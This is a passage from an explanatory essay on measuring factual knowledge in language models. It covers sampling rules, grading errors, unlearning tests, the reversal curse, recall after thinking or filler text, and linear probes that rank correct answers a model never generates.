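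They used the categories to see what happens when a model learns new facts through LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. After the model had learned ten unknown facts, about twelve times as many facts had moved down a category as up. When they mixed in ten HighlyKnown facts for each new one, the ratio fell to a little over two. The strict threshold may make these losses look worse than they are, because a fact leaves HighlyKnown if even one of the ten answers is wrong.

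Other researchers require a majority of eight answers. To compare the rules, suppose the right answer to a question is a single token that has a probability of 3% at T = 1, after any prompt, and one wrong answer has the other 97%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two probabilities, so at T = 0.5 the right answer has a probability of about 0.1%.

| Rule | Answers collected | Needed to count as known | Chance that the invented fact qualifies |
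|---|---|---|---|
| Known, as defined by Gekhman and colleagues | 10 greedy and 160 at T = 0.5 | 1 correct | 14% |
| Latent knowledge, as defined by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | 50 at T = 1 | 1 correct | 78% |
| Majority of eight | 8, here at T = 1 | 5 correct | almost 0 |
| HighlyKnown, as defined by Pletenev and colleagues | 1 for each of 10 prompts | all 10 correct | almost 0 |

SliCK collects more than three times as many answers as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi do, but it still usually misses the fact because it samples at a lower temperature. Suppose instead that the right answer had a 60% chance after nine of the ten prompts and a 40% chance after the tenth. Both rules that require only one correct answer would then almost always count the fact as known. The majority rule would do so about 59% of the time if its eight samples followed one of the nine better prompts. SliCK would still not label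 the fact HighlyKnown, because greedy decoding would give the wrong answer after the tenth prompt.

### Temperature and the average score

Test scores mostly don't change much with temperature, even though it matters so much for one fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues published a test of 1,094 questions on obscure facts for which reliable sources give different answers, such as two reported birth dates for Mother Teresa. A model has complete recall if it gives all the reported answers and no wrong one. They ran four models at T = 0 and again at T = 1, with everything else the same. The rate of complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

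The average score can stay the same when the decoding method changes, even if the verdicts on many individual facts change. If a model answers one question correctly in 70% of samples at T = 1 and another in 30%, its expected score is one out of two. If each question has only one competing wrong answer, greedy decoding always gets the first right and the second wrong. The score is still one out of two, but the verdict on the second fact has changed from "sometimes correct" to "never correct".

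This happened to quite a few questions for Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models. It had complete recall on 129 questions at T = 1 and on 124 at T = 0. Pan and colleagues tested such differences by comparing the number of questions a model gained with the number it lost, and every p-value was at least 0.53. With a net loss of five, the p-value can only be that high if about forty or more questions changed, for instance 23 lost and 18 gained. Some of these changes would probably also have occurred between two runs at T = 1, but then the verdict on whether the model knows a particular fact could still differ between runs.

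Pan and colleagues also found that averages stayed stable when questions described their subject rather than named it, for example as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. Across eight models, complete recall differed by 0.65 points on average, which is within the range expected by chance.

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found this contrast in older models on multiple-choice problems. They asked each question ten times at every temperature, and average accuracy hardly changed between T = 0 and T = 1. But on two of the ten exams they gave GPT-3.5, accuracy on individual problems varied significantly, because at T = 0 the model tended to get a problem always right or always wrong. Above T = 1, the model's text became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at around T = 1.6.

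### Marking the answers

More samples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct a marking error that repeats in every sample. Exact matching rejects correct answers that use an alternative name or are less specific than the reference. SliCK's example of an Unknown fact is that Benedict is in Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. A model that answered "Minnesota" 170 times would be right every time, but the fact would still be labelled Unknown.

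Accepting less specific answers would make guessing easier. A model that outputs one of the fifty US states at random has a 96% chance of giving "Minnesota" at least once in 160 tries. If we also accepted "the United States", the question would hardly test knowledge of Benedict.

Pletenev and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer or a listed alias anywhere. This allows for alternative names, but it also passes a response that lists several towns, only one of which is right. Measures of word overlap have a similar weakness when the reference is a full sentence. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that wrong answers could score highly on such a measure because they repeated most of the reference sentence and changed only the part that answered the question.

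Many researchers now use another model to grade answers. In the study by Pan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators in 90% to 93% of cases. It was slightly more lenient, putting complete recall 1.4 points higher on average. Errors of this size have little effect on an average, but they could make a rule that needs only one success unreliable. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, it has an 80% chance of accepting at least one of 160 wrong answers. A fact that the model never stated would then usually count as known. Checking the accepted answers by hand would catch most of these cases, and it takes little time when there are only one or two per question.

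### Testing whether a model has forgotten

It is hardest to establish that a model does not have a fact, and doing so matters most in unlearning, where developers try to remove private, dangerous or copyrighted material from a trained model. Most tests of unlearning ask each question once, with greedy decoding. Scholten and colleagues recovered much of the supposedly deleted information through simple sampling, and so found that such tests can wrongly indicate success.

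Reisizadeh and colleagues took 200 samples per question from a small Llama model that had been trained on facts about 200 invented authors and then made to unlearn the facts about 20 of them. They also tested a model trained from the start without those 20. The table shows the estimated percentage of questions about the 20 authors that each model answers correctly at least once, at T = 1. NPO, BLUR-NPO and the team's own RULE-GradDiff are unlearning methods.

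| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| After NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| After RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The model that never saw the 20 authors also reaches 62.2%, so guessing or lenient marking must account for much of the rise from left to right, which Reisizadeh and colleagues treat as a leak of information that should have been removed. In a different test, the researchers asked which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route. A model trained without the relevant news article produced the right number, 669, in one of 64 samples. That number is not hard to guess when the question mentions 666. After NPO, the model scores 12 points higher than the one that never saw the authors, and this difference is better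 evidence of remaining information than the full 74.5%.

The 4.1% for RULE-GradDiff needs a different explanation, because a merely ignorant model should guess right more often. The method collects right answers that the model still gives during unlearning and trains against those too. The model may therefore avoid these particular answers, which would require some information about what they are. Or it may have stopped giving plausible answers to such questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) raises a similar doubt about multiple-choice tests. A wrong choice after unlearning may mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model now ranks the options differently, or that it can no longer produce coherent text.

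The verdict also depends on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set top-p to 0.2 in their tests with the invented authors, the number of correct answers stayed nearly constant, even at T = 1 and with many samples. Without the restriction, correct answers increased with the number of samples even at T = 0.2. They also found that once the first token of a suppressed answer is sampled, the model often continues with high confidence. This makes rare answers easier to find, but weaker evidence that the model knows them. A model that happens to produce "Punta" may well continue with "Gorda" because it has often seen the two words together, whether or not it connects them with Toledo District.

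A model may keep traces of what it was supposed to forget even if it passes every test of its answers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the model's internal representations with those of a model retrained without the material. From samples alone, we can claim at most that, under these prompts and settings, the model gives the right answer no more often than one that never saw the fact. When the facts are about invented authors, researchers can train that second model. To do the same for Punta Gorda, somebody would have to retrain PaLM 2-S without any text that connects the town with Toledo District.

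## Is a fact known if the model recalls it only in some contexts or only after thinking?

A test that asks for a fact in only one way can't show what the model would answer if asked differently. The SliCK tests used one wording of the Toledo question and changed only the solved examples before it. We could also reword the question, ask which district has Punta Gorda as its capital, or let the model reason in writing before it answers. Models often succeed in some of these settings and fail in others, so a criterion for knowledge has to specify which ones matter.

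### Rewording and reversing the question

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) collects 328 fill-in-the-blank templates for 38 relations to test each fact in several equivalent wordings. A model contradicts itself if it completes "Homeland premiered on ___" with one channel and "Homeland originally aired on ___" with another. The task is easier than the LAMA benchmark because each model chooses only among the possible answers for the relation.

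On average across relations, the larger BERT gave the right answer under at least one template for 65.7% of the facts, under LAMA's original template for 48.1%, and under every template for 29.5%. A program that always names the most common answer scores about 23% on all three measures, because its answer never changes. BERT scores nearly three times as high as the program if it only has to be right under one template, but only slightly higher if it has to be right under all of them. RoBERTa-base, a similar model, scored 16.4% on the strictest measure, below the program. Consistency alone is no evidence of knowledge, since the program is also perfectly consistent.

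Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a more drastic failure when they swapped what the question gives and what it asks for. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model named the person from the description in 96.7% of cases but gave the description from the name in only 0.1%. When the name came first, it gave the right description from the name half the time but never the right name from the description. When asked for the name after this training, the model assigned the right one no more probability than the name of a random other person in the data, so taking more samples would not have helped.

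The evidence from real people is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise. When asked about the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child in only 33% of cases, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. They suspect that few sentences in the training data mention the parent first. GPT-4's safety training could also make it less likely to identify private people, but the Llama models they tested had no such training and showed the same gap.

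The failure depends partly on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a task of this kind for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also trained models on text in reverse word order, with names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

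If a person can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is until someone mentions Tom Cruise, we would ordinarily still say that the person knows who Cruise's mother is. A criterion that requires recall in both directions is therefore stricter than ordinary usage.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues use that stricter criterion for knowledge and a much more lenient one for storage. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, each linking two entities. The article on the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, says that three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each fact has a direct question, which asks for the entity that comes later in the text, here the bassist, and a reverse question, which asks for the band. Each question has two versions,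 one close to Wikipedia's wording and one conversational, so there are four questions per fact.

Two further tasks restore the original context. In one, the model gets the article's text up to where Paterson's name should appear and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence.

For every task q, the model gives eight responses at T = 1, and another model grades them. The score is

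g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Responses that are only partly right or that avoid the question don't count. The two definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two context tasks.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions.

If the grader can judge all eight responses, a score above 0.5 requires at least five correct ones. Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a stricter test for knowing a fact than for storing it. They argue that one success in any context is enough to show that the model stores the fact, but a model that knows it should also handle changes in the wording or direction of the question.

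They tested 13 models with and without thinking, and collected more than four million graded answers. The context tasks always ran without thinking, so that the models couldn't reason their way to a fact they did not store. They used the results to sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
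|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The paper gives two ranges for the share of facts that its strongest models encode but can't recall without thinking: 25–33% in the introduction and 26–34% in the results. The second range matches the profiles, where the relevant rows add up to 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2, another leading model in the study and newer than GPT-5, is above both ranges. It encodes 92.1% of the facts and fails to recall 35.5% directly.

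In Calderon and colleagues' results, larger models seem to recall a greater share of the facts they encode, although the researchers conclude that larger models store more without necessarily getting better at recalling it. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, encodes 14.3% of the facts and directly recalls 0.9%, or about 6% of what it encodes. The largest, with 27 billion, recalls 47% of what it encodes. Recall failures still become more common as the models grow because they encode many more facts that they could fail to recall. *LUMOS* (2026), which compares facts that did and did not appear in a model's training data, also finds that the gap between what models encode and what they express narrows as models grow.

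### Rare facts and recognition

Recall fails more often for rare facts. For facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% and directly recalls 84.6% of those. For the least visited fifth, the figures are 94.5% and 63.3%. So out of a hundred rare facts, it doesn't encode five or six, and it encodes about 35 others but doesn't directly recall them.

These figures show that failed recall accounts for most of the missing answers about rare facts, but they don't show that rarity affects recall more than encoding. The model is eleven times as likely to fail to encode a rare fact as a popular one. Among the facts it encodes, it is only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare one. The gap in encoding looks small because the context tasks are so easy for this model that it fails on few facts of either kind.

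Page views are also an indirect measure of rarity, because a popular article can contain an obscure fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) concludes that the number of training documents that state the particular fact matters most, and that page views are a better proxy for it than citation counts. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to show an even stronger effect.

Reversing the question also makes recall harder. Without thinking, GPT-5 passes both versions of the direct question for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, and both versions of the reverse question for 74%. But when the models only picked the answer from four options, the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models found them easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

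The multiple-choice results don't establish this, because the options let a model use the direction it learned. Suppose a model has learned only to go from bands to bassists, and the question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The model could check whether Love and Money leads to Paterson, and then do the same for the other three bands. The training data may also have included many of these facts in both orders, since they come from Wikipedia and other pages probably repeat them. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order in their experiment with invented people, and found no trace of the reverse association in the probabilities.

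Multiple-choice success still shows that the model has some information linking the two entities. *LUMOS* likewise finds that models can recognise infrequent facts in multiple-choice questions even when they can't reliably produce them. Whether recognition is enough for knowledge depends on the criterion. We often say that we know someone's name but can't think of it, and we test this by checking whether we recognise it.

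### How much of the gap comes from the rule?

It is easier to pass one of two tests than all four of four, even if they are equally hard. Suppose a model answers every question about a fact correctly in 60% of its responses, with or without the article's text. It then gets at least five of eight right with a probability of about 0.594. Since each response is a fresh sample, the chance that it counts as encoding the fact is

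1 − (1 − 0.594)² ≈ 0.84

and the chance that it counts as knowing the fact is

0.594⁴ ≈ 0.12

The article's text doesn't affect this model, yet it gets the verdict "encoded but not known" about 73% of the time. The problem shrinks as accuracy increases.

| Accuracy of each response | Chance of counting as encoded | Chance of counting as known |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 12% |
| 70% | 96% | 42% |
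| 80% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 98% |

Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds, including 0.99, which requires all gradable responses to a question to be correct. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. A fact that a model gets right 60% of the time would pass at that threshold only 3% of the time. These models must therefore answer most of the context tasks very reliably, and a lucky second chance can't explain their high encoding rates.

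The check is less informative about the other half of the rule, because a higher threshold makes it even harder to pass all four questions, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. Comparing the context tasks with one pair of questions at a time would be more informative. GPT-5 recalls only about 65% of its encoded facts under the full rule, but 83% if we count just the two direct questions. So about half of its apparent recall failures disappear when we ask only in the order in which Wikipedia states the fact. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures involve only the reverse questions.

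Wording seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues made 104 statistical comparisons between the formal and conversational versions and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. But they compared only the share of facts that pass under each wording, which may not be the same facts. If 80% pass under each, anywhere from 60% to 80% could pass under both. They also found that eight responses are enough to estimate the share of passing questions to within about half a percentage point, but eight may be too few to judge an individual fact near the threshold.

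They also replaced the grader, which was based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one based on GPT-5, and the two graders agreed on 98.2% of responses. They found that reverse questions were still difficult when they included facts the model had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

Even the strongest models therefore fail to recall some of the facts they encode, but how many depends heavily on whether we require recall in both directions. If we only want to know whether GPT-5 can name a band's bassist, we should expect it to fail on about a sixth of the facts it encodes, rather than a third.

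### Does the restored context give the answer away?

The context tasks provide about a hundred words from the article. If a model could work out the missing name from these words, it would pass without having stored the fact.

When Calderon and colleagues selected the facts, they tried to prevent this by using a model to reject answers that were easy to guess, such as "South Africa" in a sentence saying that an airline is based in Johannesburg. But they also told the model that the text should point strongly to a single answer. They rated "tennis player" as an excellent missing phrase after "Liam Tarquin Broady is a British professional", although a model that had never heard of Broady might well guess it.

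The smallest Gemma model encodes only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the text. But a larger model can also make better guesses from the same text, and these could account for some of the rise from 14% to 98%. The best control would be a capable model trained without the articles or anything that repeats them. If it also completed the text correctly, we would have to conclude that the answer can be inferred from the context.

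Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give a model a much smaller hint, the first token of the right answer, and let it continue. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrects between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on which of the 16 open models is tested. They compare this to how the first sound of a word can help a person who has it on the tip of their tongue.

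A first token contains some information about the answer. In English, longer first tokens help more. The gains are among the smallest in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. As with "Punta" and "Gorda", a model may also be able to complete a name without connecting it to the question.

To separate the effect of the hint from what the model already knew, Sok and colleagues compared correct starts with wrong ones that would lead to the same type of answer and had been equally probable under the model. The models continued the correct starts with higher confidence, even when these were not among their top candidates. This suggests that they hold some information about the right answer that affects their output once the answer has begun. But they rarely produce the right start unprompted, and searching over possible first letters helped little because the models still ranked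 their own wrong answers higher.

The hint also worked better when the model already ranked the right first token highly. It fixed about two thirds of the errors when that token was the model's second to fifth choice, and fewer than a third when it ranked below the top thousand. Thinking could also fix most of the errors that the hint fixed, which suggests that many of them were failures of recall.

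### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking can help a model recall a fact, such as who played bass in a band, though the reason is less obvious than in mathematics, where a problem can require several steps. In the models that Calderon and colleagues tested with built-in thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but did not know directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest, and reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two.

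Some of these facts may have benefited from a second test. If each response has an 80% chance of being correct, a fact has a 21% chance of failing the rule for knowing, and one that fails has a 79% chance of passing an identical retest. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that some known facts become unknown when thinking is on. But in most of the models with built-in thinking, thinking also raised the share of questions that they answered correctly almost every time, which a retest alone would not do. Gemma 3 has no built-in thinking and was only instructed to reason step by step. With that instruction, it answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently.

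In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking improves recall. They tested three models whose thinking could be switched on and off, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Thinking increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, and nearly doubled that share for one model. Questions labelled as requiring several steps did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

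Thinking may help because it gives the model extra computation, regardless of what the thoughts contain. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on one dataset, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With its own thoughts, the model scored about 28% and 57% on almost the same questions, so meaningless text produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

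A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, which shows that the benefit doesn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On the first dataset, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. No amount of filler matched real thinking on a measure that gives more weight to success within many attempts.

The content of the thoughts also seems to matter. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, and removed any that repeated the question or linked the answer to it. They then turned thinking off and gave the model the question and the remaining facts. This recovered most of the gain that thinking had produced in success over many attempts, and worked considerably better than filler of similar length. The facts still helped, though less, when a stricter filter removed every mention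 of the answer. The researchers call this effect factual priming.

For instance, the model answered incorrectly when first asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With thinking off, it also named Birendra when given the list of the other kings, but named the seventh king when given filler instead.

The facts a model recalls in this way can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them using a model that could search the web. On one dataset, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the intermediate facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other dataset, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

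They also compared different attempts at the same question, because hard questions could cause both false intermediate facts and wrong answers. For each question, they used the success rate of attempts with only correct facts to predict the success rate of attempts with at least one false fact. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which they interpret as harm from the false facts. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because random error in the first success rate would push the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm, and some questions had as few as ten attempts of each kind.

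Correct intermediate facts can help identify good answers, even without a causal explanation. When Gekhman and colleagues simulated choosing only attempts that stated facts, all of them correct, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on one dataset and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other.

### Training a model to recall

If a model stores more facts than it recalls, training might improve its recall without teaching it new ones. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give the rewarded ones. They let it think about trivia questions and rewarded it for correct final answers, regardless of how it reached them.

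Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same trivia dataset, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions that people had typed into Google. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions, it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Training did not visibly improve the model's thinking. Its thoughts on trivia questions grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the right answer often appeared earlier in them. Before training, the model deliberated confusedly and attributed "Plain Tales from the Hills" to a writer called Abdul Hamid, but afterwards it wrote Rudyard Kipling immediately. Ma and Hewitt remark that the trained model sometimes seems to just guess more accurately.

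Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show that thinking may not be necessary for such gains. They trained three models with the same kind of reward but told them to answer immediately, and they removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to the original scores. On the Google questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%. Accuracy on SimpleQA again showed no real improvement.

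Before the training, they drew 128 samples for each test question. Among the questions that a model first got wrong under greedy decoding, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. The trained models often got as many questions right in one or two attempts as the original models had in 16 or 32, but with 256 attempts the original models nearly caught up.

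Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing answers more probable. The removal of overlapping facts supports this, because the training could not have taught the models the tested answers directly. The conclusion is less secure for questions where all 128 samples were wrong. A model could still have a success probability of up to about 2% on such a question, so training may have made an existing answer more probable, but some of the newly correct answers could also be better guesses.

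If we judge knowledge by greedy answers, these models came to know thousands of facts that nobody taught them during this training. It seems more natural to say that they already had most of this information and became better at using it. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that some hidden knowledge may consist of encoded facts that the model could state in the right context.

### Did the model know an answer that it worked out?

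Thinking can also lead a model to an answer that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking where Oasis played their first show, which was at the Boardwalk. A model could recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands often played, and then make an informed guess. Writing the same sentences could help another model recall the fact itself, and the two models' thoughts and answers would look identical.

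Thinking recovers far more encoded facts than unencoded ones, which is the main evidence for recall. Calderon and colleagues give the share of unencoded facts recovered as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another, while the range implied by the profiles is about 4–19%. These percentages are based on few facts, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 and recovered about six of them.

They also argue that their questions need no inference, because a single stored fact answers each one. But a model may still use inference where it isn't needed. A model that encodes a fact about Oasis probably also encodes more of the related facts about the band, which would give it more to reason from.

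The experiment with filler text provides better evidence, because "Let me think." contains no information about the answer. When accuracy rises after such text, the additional correct answers must depend on information in the model's parameters, even if the model combines several pieces of it. A single case is weak evidence, though, because the model may be guessing. In one example, the model was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after filler text, but both answers could have been guesses.

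We could give the same list of extracted facts to a capable model that had never learned the answer. If that model also answered correctly, the list would be enough to infer the answer. If only the original model did, the list would have helped it recall something it had stored. We make the same distinction with people. Someone who remembers a name by going through the alphabet already knew it, while someone who calculates a date from other dates may never have learned it.

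The Nepalese kings fall in between. The model had to supply Birendra's name itself, so it must have stored something about the succession. But it may never have stored that he was the tenth king, which it could work out by counting. It would be counted as knowing the answer only if the test allowed thinking. Whether it did know depends partly on whether knowing some facts includes knowing what follows from them, a question about the logical closure of belief.

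## Can a model hold an answer that it never gives?

A model can fail to give an answer under one prompt and still give it in another context or after thinking. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for a more extreme case, in which a model never gives the right answer in 1,000 samples although its hidden states rank that answer above every wrong one. Calling this knowledge requires a definition that doesn't depend on what the model generates.

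### Knowledge as correct ranking

Their definition asks how well a model can be used to separate right answers from plausible wrong ones. For the fact that the capital of France is Paris, it starts from three sets:

- all the ways of asking the question, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?"
- all plausible answers, meaning every name for every city
- all correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris"

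Every correct answer forms a pair with every plausible wrong one. A scoring method S assigns a number to each combination of question and answer, and for one question q the degree of knowledge is

K_q = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

where a is the correct answer in a pair and ã the wrong one. K is the average of K_q over all the ways of asking. K* equals 1 if K = 1, and 0 otherwise, so it marks the facts for which the method ranks every pair correctly.

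K resembles AUROC, but AUROC usually pools the answers to many questions, while K only compares answers to the same question. Suppose a method scores every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1. Its AUROC could be high, because a model's answers to easy questions are more often right, but its K would be 0 for every question, because all the pairs are tied and ties don't count.

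Knowledge in this sense is always relative to a scoring method, and the same model can have a K of 0.3 under one method and 1 under another. Gekhman and colleagues divide the methods by the information they use. External methods may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. They tested three:

- the answer probability, P(a | q)
- its length-normalised form, P(a | q)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens, which makes up for the fact that longer answers tend to have lower probabilities
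- P(True), for which the model has to judge a proposed answer

Internal methods may also use the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, which takes the hidden state h that the model computes for a question and answer at one layer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct as

1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

with weights w and b learned from labelled examples. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

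average K (internal) > highest average K (external) + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. One internal method is enough to show hidden knowledge, but it has to beat every possible external method.

### Who makes the Volvo B58?

The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58 and scored two correct and four wrong answers.

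| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
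| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability orders three of them correctly, because it ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and puts "Volvo Buses" last. Length normalisation reduces this to two, because it lifts the longer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) gets five pairs right. It ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, and the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

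K doesn't depend on how large the scores are. All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so if we used the probe to accept or reject answers one at a time, we would reject "Volvo Buses" along with the rest. "Volvo" also scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

The example explains the method well, but it is weak evidence of stored knowledge. The question contains the word "Volvo", so somebody who had never heard of the B58 might also put the two Volvo answers first. The 1,000 answers that the model generated never included "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, but they did include "Volvo", as we would expect from its probability of 1.2%. If one correct sample is enough to count as knowing, Gemma knows who makes the bus.

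### The main comparison

For the full study, Gekhman and colleagues chose four relations whose answers are hard to guess and fairly unambiguous: a book's author, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a person's spouse. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each, and collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at T = 1 per question. For 64% of the questions, the dataset's own answer was not among these, so they added it. They used only one wording per question, so their K does not measure whether a ranking stays the same when the question is reworded.

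Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the candidate answers. In a manual check, 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the relation. Exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the right answers. The remaining errors matter more for K* than for K, because one wrong label can turn a perfect ranking into an imperfect one.

The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, with each correct answer paired with a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2. If the training data had instead been the model's answers to all kinds of questions, most of the right answers would have come from questions it knew and most of the wrong ones from questions it didn't. The probe could then have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

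The probe had a higher average K than any external method in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent, for example, to the best external method ranking 50% of the pairs correctly and the probe 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best external method every time, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without it. So these models can judge answers better than they can produce them. Part of that ability is not hidden, since P(True) uses only output probabilities.

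### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. After that many independent failures, we can be 95% confident that the model answers correctly less than 0.3% of the time under this prompt. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues also used a stricter test, counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any form, the dataset's answer had a probability below 1%, and K* = 1. These made up 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those without a correct sample.

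Chance can't explain a figure that high. Based on the number of candidates the judge marked, the spouse questions had an average of more than 200 different candidates each. If we put 200 candidates in random order, a single right answer has only a 1 in 200 chance of coming first.

The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the probe or another method chooses among the samples.

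| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, missing answer supplied | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

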